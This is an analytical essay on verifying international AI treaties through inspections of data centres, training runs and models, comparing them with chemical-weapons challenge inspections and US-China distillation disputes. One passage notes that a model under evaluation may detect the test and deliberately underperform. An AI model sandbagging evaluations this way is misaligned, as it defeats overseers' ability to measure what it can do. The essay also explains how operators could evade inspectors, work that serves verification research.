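A regulator investigating a company has several advantages over a government that suspects another government. It can fine the company or keep its product off the market, and the company can't retaliate by inspecting the regulator. The regulator also doesn't have to persuade dozens of states that its evidence is good. The Commission risks little if an evaluation finds nothing, because it can begin one without publicly accusing the company of cheating. Most of the reasons that may have kept governments from requesting challenge inspections are therefore weak or absent for regulators, and the AI Office's quick use of formal requests is consistent with this.

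However, these advantages depend on the company wanting something the regulator controls. A developer that sells nothing in Europe has no need to satisfy the AI Office. Neither does a secret government programme with no products to sell, and a military one would fall largely outside the AI Act. Challenge inspections are meant for sites like these, whereas the Commission's power is more like the OPCW's routine visits to declared chemical plants.

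A national regulator's findings may not reassure foreign governments either. If an auditor paid by an American company reports that its models are under control, China has little reason to believe it, particularly if Chinese experts can't check the work. The US would have as little reason to believe an audit by a Chinese ministry. A treaty could deal with this by using international inspectors or letting each side inspect the other.

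The EU's power is a partial exception, because it lets a foreign authority examine American companies without the American government's permission. But Article 92 binds the company and does not require the American government to help the evaluators. If a company refused to hand over its weights, or American law forbade it to send them abroad, the Commission could fine the company or exclude its model from the EU market, but could not send officials into an American data centre.

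If a treaty gave other states a right to inspect AI developers, the American government would owe them access and would have to obtain it from private companies under its own law. It already faces this problem with CWC inspections, because an American plant owner who refuses entry can force it to get a warrant. A voluntary accord gives officials no power to compel a reluctant AI company, so Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring access before the United States could reliably admit foreign inspectors to a private laboratory.

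## What could inspectors find at an AI data centre?

Inspectors inside a data centre would find some violations easier to prove than a secret nerve-agent plant, and others much harder. Chips are bulky, use a lot of power and stay in place unless someone moves them. But the evidence of what they have computed is mostly in files that the suspect controls. How hard an accusation would be to prove therefore depends on whether it concerns an undeclared cluster of chips, a training run above an agreed limit, banned research, or a model with banned abilities.

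### Undeclared clusters

Finding 500 H100s in an undeclared warehouse would prove a violation of the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, whatever the chips had been computing. Chemical inspectors often have a harder job, since chlorine and tear gas are illegal only for certain purposes. Large numbers of chips are also hard to remove before an inspection. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, and an operator with five days' notice would have to disconnect them, load them onto lorries and get them past anyone watching the gates. The empty hall would still have its power supply and cooling plant, although ordinary data centres have those too.

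The harder problem is knowing which building to enter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what clusters of different sizes look like from outside. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and releases the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower, so it stands out in satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, although four is a small sample.

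Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre uses about the same power day and night, but so do cold stores and bitcoin mines, and the suspected state may own the utility that holds the records.

Sales records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. They think nobody could confidently rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it.

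Even so, an accuser would often be in a better position than the United States was with Iran, whose alleged chemical stockpile had no publicly known location. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, so the accuser could name the site without endangering an informant.

### A banned training run in 69 hours

A late inspection would be much less useful against a training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. A procedure like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) can leave 120 hours, or 432,000 seconds, between notice and access. In that time the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴.

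An operator that started a run when the notice arrived would therefore pass the limit after 69 hours and have two more days to copy the model and wipe the disks. A whole violation could fit inside the five-day delay. More likely, an offender would already have been training for weeks and would use the five days to finish and remove the evidence.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take at the same speed per chip.

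| H100s or equivalent | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 69 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | About 9½ months |

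The draft treaty article on challenge inspections would allow a delay of 24 hours before inspectors get access. In that time, 10,000 chips could complete only about a third of a banned training run, but 100,000 chips could complete three. The delay would matter less if the limit on training compute were higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with outright limits, and two of them set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach that.

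Chemical inspectors can tolerate a five-day delay partly because nerve agents leave residues that survive cleaning. AI chips hold no comparable trace of past use. Their working memory empties when the power goes off, and ordinary chips don't record which models they have trained. A cluster that normally answers customers' questions could spend three days on a banned training run and look the same afterwards.

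The run would leave traces elsewhere. The operator's software logs which jobs ran on which chips, and engineers save copies of a model during training in case something fails. The operator can delete these files in minutes. It will probably keep the finished model, since that was the purpose of the violation, but it could move the model off the site. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. The power company's meter readings are harder for the operator to erase. They may show that the chips were busy, though probably not what they were doing.

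An operator could also spread the run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Inspectors at any one site would see only part of the work and might not find enough to prove that the whole run had broken the limit.

### Research on eight chips

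Banned research would be even harder to prove. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Around half of those innovations had taken the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. The draft agreement would let anyone keep eight H100s without monitoring, and at the speed in the earlier example, those chips would perform 10²¹ operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

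Inspectors would have to rely on witnesses and written records. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of notebooks, messages and code might find evidence. A researcher may also remember an experiment years after someone has deleted the results. Whistleblower programmes could encourage witnesses to come forward. Scher's model is an American programme for financial crime, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But AI systems already do part of the research, and if they come to do nearly all of it, few human witnesses may be left.

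Scher suggests another way to catch banned research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a large cluster to test and use its discoveries. If treaty inspectors monitored most large clusters, they could check the training code there for methods nobody had seen before. This would make small-scale cheating less useful, though it would not stop a laboratory with its own large secret cluster.

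A model with banned abilities is easier to examine, if inspectors can get hold of it. They can test it repeatedly as long as a copy exists, whereas a chemist may use up a sample. If the model carries out a task that the treaty forbids, such as planning a cyberattack, that is good evidence. If it fails, the inspectors learn much less, because the operator may have handed over a weaker version or the model may have detected the test and underperformed. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. An accuser whose inspectors found nothing would therefore face the same problem as it does with chemical weapons.

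Outsiders may not know about the most capable models. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three models it had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, reports that the newest scored 186.3 on the company's index of abilities, while its strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Inspectors who tested only the public models would have underestimated what the company had.

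### Which checks could inspectors use now?

Counting chips is the simplest check. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says governments could start almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Some checks could be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which it considers relatively established, and a newer idea in which officials ask a buyer to return a chip at short notice.

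A chip count gives inspectors only a loose upper bound on how much a site has computed. In a year, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the draft limit. To rule out a banned run, inspectors also need to know how the site used the chips.

The operator can keep a record of every job, and inspectors can add up the hours. At the speed in the example, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 are too few for a banned run. But after two months the unexplained hours add up to 720,000, which is enough. Inspectors would therefore have to demand more accurate records over longer periods, or find another way to show that the unexplained hours did not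 all go into the same model.

Inspectors would also need to know that the records were true. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring a site's power use to estimate how much computing took place, and comparing the estimate with the declared jobs. Inspectors could then re-run part of a job. If the operator says that a certain batch of data turned one saved version of a model into the next, inspectors could load the first version, repeat that stretch of training and see whether they get the second. A few stretches chosen at random would be enough, because the operator can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

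Re-running is not ready for use between rivals. It needs a computer cluster that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool the check. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can also stop a re-run from matching the original exactly, even when nobody has cheated. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without leaving room to cheat.

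Inspectors could also keep a record of all the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables and computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. The inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching messages for a secure facility to check. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there has been.

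This would largely remove the operator's advantage from five days' notice. The inspectors would already hold the fingerprints when an accusation arose, so the operator couldn't delete the messages and then pretend they had never existed. But the design monitors only the cables, so other inspectors would have to stop people from carrying disks out or installing a hidden transmitter. It also doesn't cover undeclared sites. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

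Chips could also provide evidence of their location and use. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places and sign each answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. But if the owner extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. More advanced chips could also log what they were computing. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with on-chip checks and say that states might have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on monitor in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

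The methods that are ready are therefore mostly the old ones: counting, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research on them has made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches the somewhat more hopeful conclusion that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some of these agreements could be verified with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Much of this work is still mainly theoretical. In 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that industry and government build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, which is a sensible next step.

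### Can inspectors check a model without copying it?

A competitor who learns a trade secret from a chemical inspector still has to build a plant to use it, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. A data centre may also hold customers' private messages and military work. Governments and companies would both have strong reasons to limit what inspectors could see.

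Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, so a count reveals relatively little confidential information. Scher and Thiergart describe another measure with the same advantage, a limit on the speed of connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry text answers to customers, but it would be too slow for the group to take an efficient part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing the models' outputs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose the limit with minor changes to existing equipment.

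Checks on the content of a job need more protection for confidential information. Some chips can run programs in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Inspectors could put a test there and the company its model, and both would see only the result. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Scher suggests that an AI system could similarly read a company's code and report only whether it contained banned methods. But each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system or tricked it.

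Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. In their design, the hashes travel to the inspectors along an optical fibre, and a passive splitter sends the operator a copy of the signal. This lets the operator confirm that the inspectors are receiving only hashes. The messages themselves would go only to the secure facility, which would report whether they matched the declared work without showing them to the inspectors.

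The CWC's "blinding" software protects secrets by giving inspectors less information, so finding nothing is weaker evidence of compliance. Hashes could work better, because inspectors can later ask for a full check of any record. But that check depends on the secure facility, and two rivals would have to agree on who built it, who guarded it and what it could report.

### When less compute is enough

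A count of training operations is useful evidence only if it indicates what a model can do, and that connection is weakening. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

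His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that it had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has been urging a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The draft agreement's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would probably still have stopped most of these runs, but it may not stay low enough for long. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, in about two and a half years developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached a given level with the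 least compute, and estimates a reduction of 16 to 60 times a year. The same hundredfold drop would then take between 13 and 20 months. The draft agreement would ban research into better algorithms to slow this progress, but inspectors would be less likely to find violations of that ban than any others.

A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep up, but then smaller clusters would matter, and those with fewer than about 10,000 chips start to look like hospitals and hotels. An accuser would need better evidence to name a site, and inspectors would have to account for more of each site's hours.

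Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments and on generating data. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the news very bad for treaties based on compute, but a commenter replied that Kaplan's figures describe most of Anthropic's models and that the strongest may have used more. A cluster of 100,000 undeclared chips would be alarming whatever the latest algorithms were. The evidence is weaker for small clusters and for runs only slightly above a limit.

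Governments could instead limit what models can do, but they would need a measure that developers couldn't easily manipulate. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objected that this measure doesn't capture what a model learns in those later stages. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of abilities and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, but GPT-4.5 had the lower, and therefore better, loss (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

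Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To look worse on tests of ability, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests. This is a fair argument for using such tests with commercial developers, but a weaker one for using them with a secret government laboratory, which has no customers.

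## Would governments demand inspections of each other's AI facilities?

A meaningful AI treaty would almost have to include the United States and China, and each would be the other's main suspect. Syria relied on Russia's veto in the Security Council for protection, but both of these countries have their own. On the two-member starting council that Scher and colleagues propose, they might not need a veto, because majority rule would let either one block an inspection.

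If the treaty instead let requests go ahead almost automatically, as the CWC does, each government would still have to expect a request in return. An Iranian request to inspect an American base under the CWC might mainly have embarrassed the US government, but a Chinese request under an AI treaty could bring experts from America's closest competitor into leading American laboratories.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Say Washington is 80 percent sure that a Chinese site is breaking the treaty, and inspectors would detect a real violation half the time. Washington then has a 40 percent chance of getting proof. Suppose that proof is worth 10 points to it, a null result costs it 2, and a Chinese inspection in return costs it 3. On average, a request gains 4 points from proof, loses 1.2 from null results and loses 3 from the return inspection. Washington ends up 0.2 points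 worse off, so it doesn't ask. Without the return inspection, it would be 2.8 points better off. (The points are invented, but an accuser would face the same problem whenever retaliation was certain and proof was not.)

### What inspectors could learn besides compliance

Daley imagines a modest agreement in which the two countries declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might ask for chip inventories, the layout of chip connections, network traffic and details of the training job. They could use the same information to work out how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which facilities did national security work and how a leading laboratory organised its training.

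The United States would probably worry most about the theft of model weights. Its officials already complain about distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026), but a stolen copy of the weights would have them all.

China might worry more about its chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inventory would show American officials how many better chips had reached China anyway, and perhaps how well Chinese-made ones worked. They could use this information to tighten export controls, so an inspection could hurt China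 even if it had obeyed the treaty.

Both governments would also want to hide military work, which is hard to separate from civilian AI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This is good advice for new buildings but doesn't help much if an army already uses a commercial data centre.

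An inspector who sees a site's power supply, cooling and guards learns how to disable the site. Iran had a similar worry about nuclear inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that an inspected state can verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state. The inspected state would also have to consider what better AI might infer from the same data years later. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to ask for extra access.

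A narrower inspection would expose less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and examining a few randomly chosen chips or racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Governments could probably accept this more easily, but it would not settle suspicions about undeclared sites.

### How the two governments handled the distillation charges

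The dispute over distillation is the best available evidence of how Washington and Beijing treat accusations about AI when neither has a right to inspect. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said the accusation could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, but the visit went ahead in May.

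In July American officials privately raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, a White House official publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, and Bessent threatened sanctions. Within days China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026).

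On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a more detailed accusation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of interactions, MeriTalk reports. They listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

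The next day China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and in the same reply called for more cooperation (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). The commerce ministry responded more sharply, calling distillation a common practice that American companies also used and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times).

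The accusation did little visible damage to relations. Less than three weeks later, the two governments finished a summit in Washington at which they agreed on the AI incident channel and extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News. In November the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where the two leaders still hugged briefly (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States is evidently willing to accuse China in public despite the risk of giving offence.

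An inspection request might provoke stronger retaliation than an accusation, though. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies, and sending foreign inspectors into DeepSeek's offices would be much closer to action than an advisory was. China could retaliate with trade restrictions as well as an inspection request of its own. It has already restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry needs, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

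China's reply in July also suggests how it would use a right to inspect. China answered the American charge by accusing the United States of the same thing, much as Iran had done in 2003. If a treaty had banned distillation and let members demand inspections, China could have answered an American request with an almost identical one.

The dispute is weaker evidence about whether Washington would have asked for an inspection. Much of the evidence was presumably in American companies' own records of who had queried their models, so American investigators could build a case without entering China. CISA responded by urging the companies to protect their platforms. Distillation is also not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Even if inspectors had found Claude's answers in a Chinese company's training data, the dispute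 might have remained unsettled, because the two governments disagreed about whether using them was wrong. A treaty with a clear limit on training compute would avoid that problem.

Chen and Li complained that the American agencies had given no evidence. Inspectors could have supplied some, but neither government appears to have proposed inviting them.

### Allies with data centres and chip factories

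A suspicious training run might take place outside both the United States and China. Chinese organisations rent computing power in overseas data centres, and the American restrictions of November 2026 cover some of those centres. To inspect one, Washington would need the host country's permission as well as a treaty with China. Daley accepts that a real agreement would depend on such hosts. A treaty between only the United States and China would not oblige a host to admit inspectors. The host might welcome them to prove that it had done nothing wrong, or refuse in order to keep a large customer.

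Chipmakers' sales records are among the best ways to find undeclared chips, but Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China is very unlikely to accept Taiwan as an equal party to a treaty, so inspectors might have to rely on informal arrangements to get those records.

The American government has been cautious about giving even a close ally access to AI models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).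 So the dispute was short, but it concerned British experts testing models with the companies' consent. Chinese inspectors with a legal right to enter would meet much more resistance.

Allies could also request inspections on a large power's behalf, as Tucker suggested in the Iranian case. An ally with no leading AI laboratories would have less to lose from a return inspection, though China could still punish it through trade. Under a two-party treaty, however, only the two parties could request inspections.

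### Companies on both sides of the argument

American AI companies would probably lobby for inspections of their Chinese competitors and against inspections of themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, so they have an interest in inspections that could check those claims. But if inspections were reciprocal, they would also have to let Chinese inspectors near their most valuable property.

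AI companies have no AI treaty to challenge in court, so the best guide to what they might seek is the exceptions that the US Congress made to Chemical Weapons Convention inspections. They could ask for similar exceptions, such as a ban on taking data out of a data centre.

Owners could also obstruct an inspection just by delaying it. If each company on a shared site could insist on a separate warrant, as in an American CWC inspection, inspectors might wait a long time to enter a cloud data centre with many customers. If the legal argument took three days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a training run above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in that time.

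Chinese companies would have less chance of defeating Beijing in court, but local officials might protect a data centre that brought their region investment and prestige, for example by warning its managers before an inspection. Beijing would then have to decide whether to expose a violation that it might not have ordered.

Private ownership of AI facilities would not necessarily prevent inspections. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years at the gates of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the American company Hercules. However, Hercules was a defence contractor with strong reasons to cooperate with the US government, and the inspectors could check what left the plant without learning how Hercules made its rocket motors.

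### Why AI might be different

Governments may be more willing to demand inspections if a violation could endanger them within weeks. Iran's alleged chemical stockpile was worrying but unlikely to change the balance of power, whereas a secret AI model that could break into military networks might change it. In the earlier calculation, doubling the value of proof to 20 points would leave Washington 3.8 points better off for requesting an inspection, even if it faced one in return.

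But a more dangerous technology also makes the accuser's own secrets more valuable. If the losses from a null result and a return inspection doubled too, Washington would end up 0.4 points worse off. A government in a hurry might also prefer a faster option, such as a cyberattack on the suspected site. Daley points out that catching a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, and therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

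High stakes could also prevent countries from agreeing to a treaty. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has little reason to let its rival monitor it. According to Chen and Li, Bessent has said of the competition with China that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Someone who believes this may be eager to inspect China but very reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

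A better reason for optimism is that large data centres are easy to see, so an accuser would often know which site to name. However, a treaty would presumably put the largest sites under routine monitoring, leaving challenge inspections for smaller or hidden ones, where the evidence would be weaker. The accuser's own large data centres would also be easy to see, so the accused would know where to send inspectors in return.

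Washington and Beijing could instead copy the missile treaties and give each other a fixed number of inspections a year. If Beijing were going to use its whole quota anyway, a request from Washington would not bring any extra Chinese inspectors. The 3 points for the return inspection would drop out of the earlier calculation, and requesting an inspection would leave Washington 2.8 points better off. This is probably the strongest argument that governments would use a right to inspect AI facilities.

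Both governments would have to accept the quota, though. When they inspected each other's missiles, Washington and Moscow had roughly equal forces, and each could already destroy the other. Daley doubts that an AI race offers a comparable basis for restraint, since one side might hope to win it permanently. The missile inspectors also counted large objects at listed bases, whereas AI inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, the two governments could use a quota to count chips. They would accept a count more easily than a search of a laboratory, but the New START experience suggests that even counting might stop if relations collapsed.

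### Regulators that need a company's goodwill

A domestic regulator faces no return inspection, but it may have to worry about losing access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developers agree. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. The institute could do little about this. It has a reason to be polite, because a developer that disliked its last report can withhold the next model. The IAEA was in a similar position in North Korea, where it lost nearly all its access after demanding to see two disputed sites. It is not publicly known whether the institute has ever softened a finding to keep its access.

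The European Commission's AI Office has less reason to hold back, since it can fine companies that refuse. But it still benefits from companies' goodwill, as when OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission early about their models' break-ins. If companies learn that volunteering information leads straight to formal demands, they may volunteer less, unless the law requires them to report.

Regulators also answer to governments that want their own companies to win. An American official who orders a leading laboratory to stop work for an inspection may have to justify giving China the extra weeks. Even so, the US government has been willing to confront American companies. Chen and Li, citing the Financial Times, note that in 2026 it used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But restricting access, unlike an inspection, didn't require officials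 to find out anything the company was hiding.

Finding hidden things is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scale of AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale think this level is not yet feasible. A regulator could therefore inspect a company, find nothing and still be unsure, just as a government could after inspecting another state. But the regulator would lose much less by asking for an inspection, because it could return a month later without causing a diplomatic incident.

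## Which rules would get an inspection right used, and how much use is enough?

An inspection right that nobody uses might still deter violations. If it does, rules that encourage more requests would add friction but little security. Whether an unused right can deter would-be cheaters depends on how likely they think an inspection is, how likely inspectors are to find the violation, and how much getting caught would harm them.

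### What it takes to deter

Cheating does not pay if:

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that a secret programme is worth 10 points to a government, that getting caught costs it 50, and that inspectors detect a real violation 40 percent of the time. The chance of an inspection must then exceed one half, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 is exactly 10. If the chance is only 5 percent, the penalty must exceed 500. (This assumes that a government keeps its gain even when caught. If it loses that too, the first threshold falls from 50 to about 42 percent.)

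The table gives the chance of inspection that would deter a government with 10 points to gain.

| Penalty | Inspectors detect 20% of violations | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No chance is high enough | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| 100 | Over 50% | Over 25% | Over 12.5% |
| 500 | Over 10% | Over 5% | Over 2.5% |

A government thinking of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has good reason to think a challenge inspection is unlikely. There were none in the 28 years to July 2025. If they came at random, averaging one a decade across all members, the chance of that would be only 6 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at one a decade, if five states were equally likely targets, a secret programme lasting two and a half years would face about a 5 percent chance of inspection. To deter the violation, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain, but the Organisation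 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) punished Syria by suspending its vote.

According to the table, inspectors must visit half of the sites where somebody is cheating, not half of all sites. If intelligence agencies could reliably narrow 500 sites to ten, five inspections a year among those ten would reach the 50 percent threshold. Without that help, inspectors would need to make 250 a year.

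### Deterrent or empty threat?

The absence of requests could mean that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating or that nobody takes it seriously, so we need other evidence to tell which. The best evidence would be records of a government that considered a secret programme and dropped it for fear of inspectors. Such records seldom come out while the government is in power. The documents that Syria's new authorities have handed over might show whether Assad's officials ever worried about a challenge inspection or spent money preparing for one.

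The timing of violations could also help show whether the right deterred cheating. If it once deterred governments because they expected others to use it, cheating should have become more common as years passed without a request. Tucker records that by 2002 some officials already feared the right would lose its credibility, and therefore any power to deter. But governments have many reasons to start or stop weapons programmes, and outsiders know of too few cases to find a trend.

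The strongest evidence against deterrence is that governments publicly accuse others of cheating without requesting inspections. Each time, would-be violators learn that even open suspicion is unlikely to bring inspectors. Syria also hid weapons for more than a decade while it was a member. The right to request an inspection may have deterred governments with less to gain from cheating, but it failed to deter Syria, the case where members needed it most.

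### What inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s as inspection games, in which one player decides when to inspect and the other decides whether and when to cheat. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field to arms control analysis. Researchers have since applied it to tax audits, pollution and fare dodging.

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) work through a simple example. Inspectors visit a site at the end of every year, when they are certain to find any violation. They can also make one extra visit, after the first, second or third quarter. The operator can start cheating at the beginning of the year or just after any of those quarters ends, and it gains more the longer it goes undetected.

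The inspectors do best to draw the date of the extra visit at random, with a one-third chance of the first date, one-half of the second and one-sixth of the third. However well the operator times its violation, the violation will then last at most 1.83 quarters on average, compared with four without the extra visit. The operator will stay honest if the penalty outweighs the gain from 1.83 quarters of cheating. If the extra visit misses 60 percent of violations, the figure rises to 2.87 quarters.

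Inspectors can follow this plan without knowing the size of the gain or the penalty, neither of which anyone can measure very well. More visits are not always better. In another of the book's examples, inspectors check up to 100 seals and want to catch a violation within six months on average. They can do this with one extra visit a year that checks 84 seals, or with three that check 46 each, for a total of 138.

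Challenge inspections have no backstop like the year-end visit in these examples, which finds everything. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that an inspectorate can gain by announcing a strategy and binding itself to follow it, particularly where false alarms are unavoidable. Nobody has made such a commitment for challenge inspections under the CWC. A government decides afresh in each dispute, and each time it can find a good reason to wait. The more promising remedies take some of that decision away from the government.

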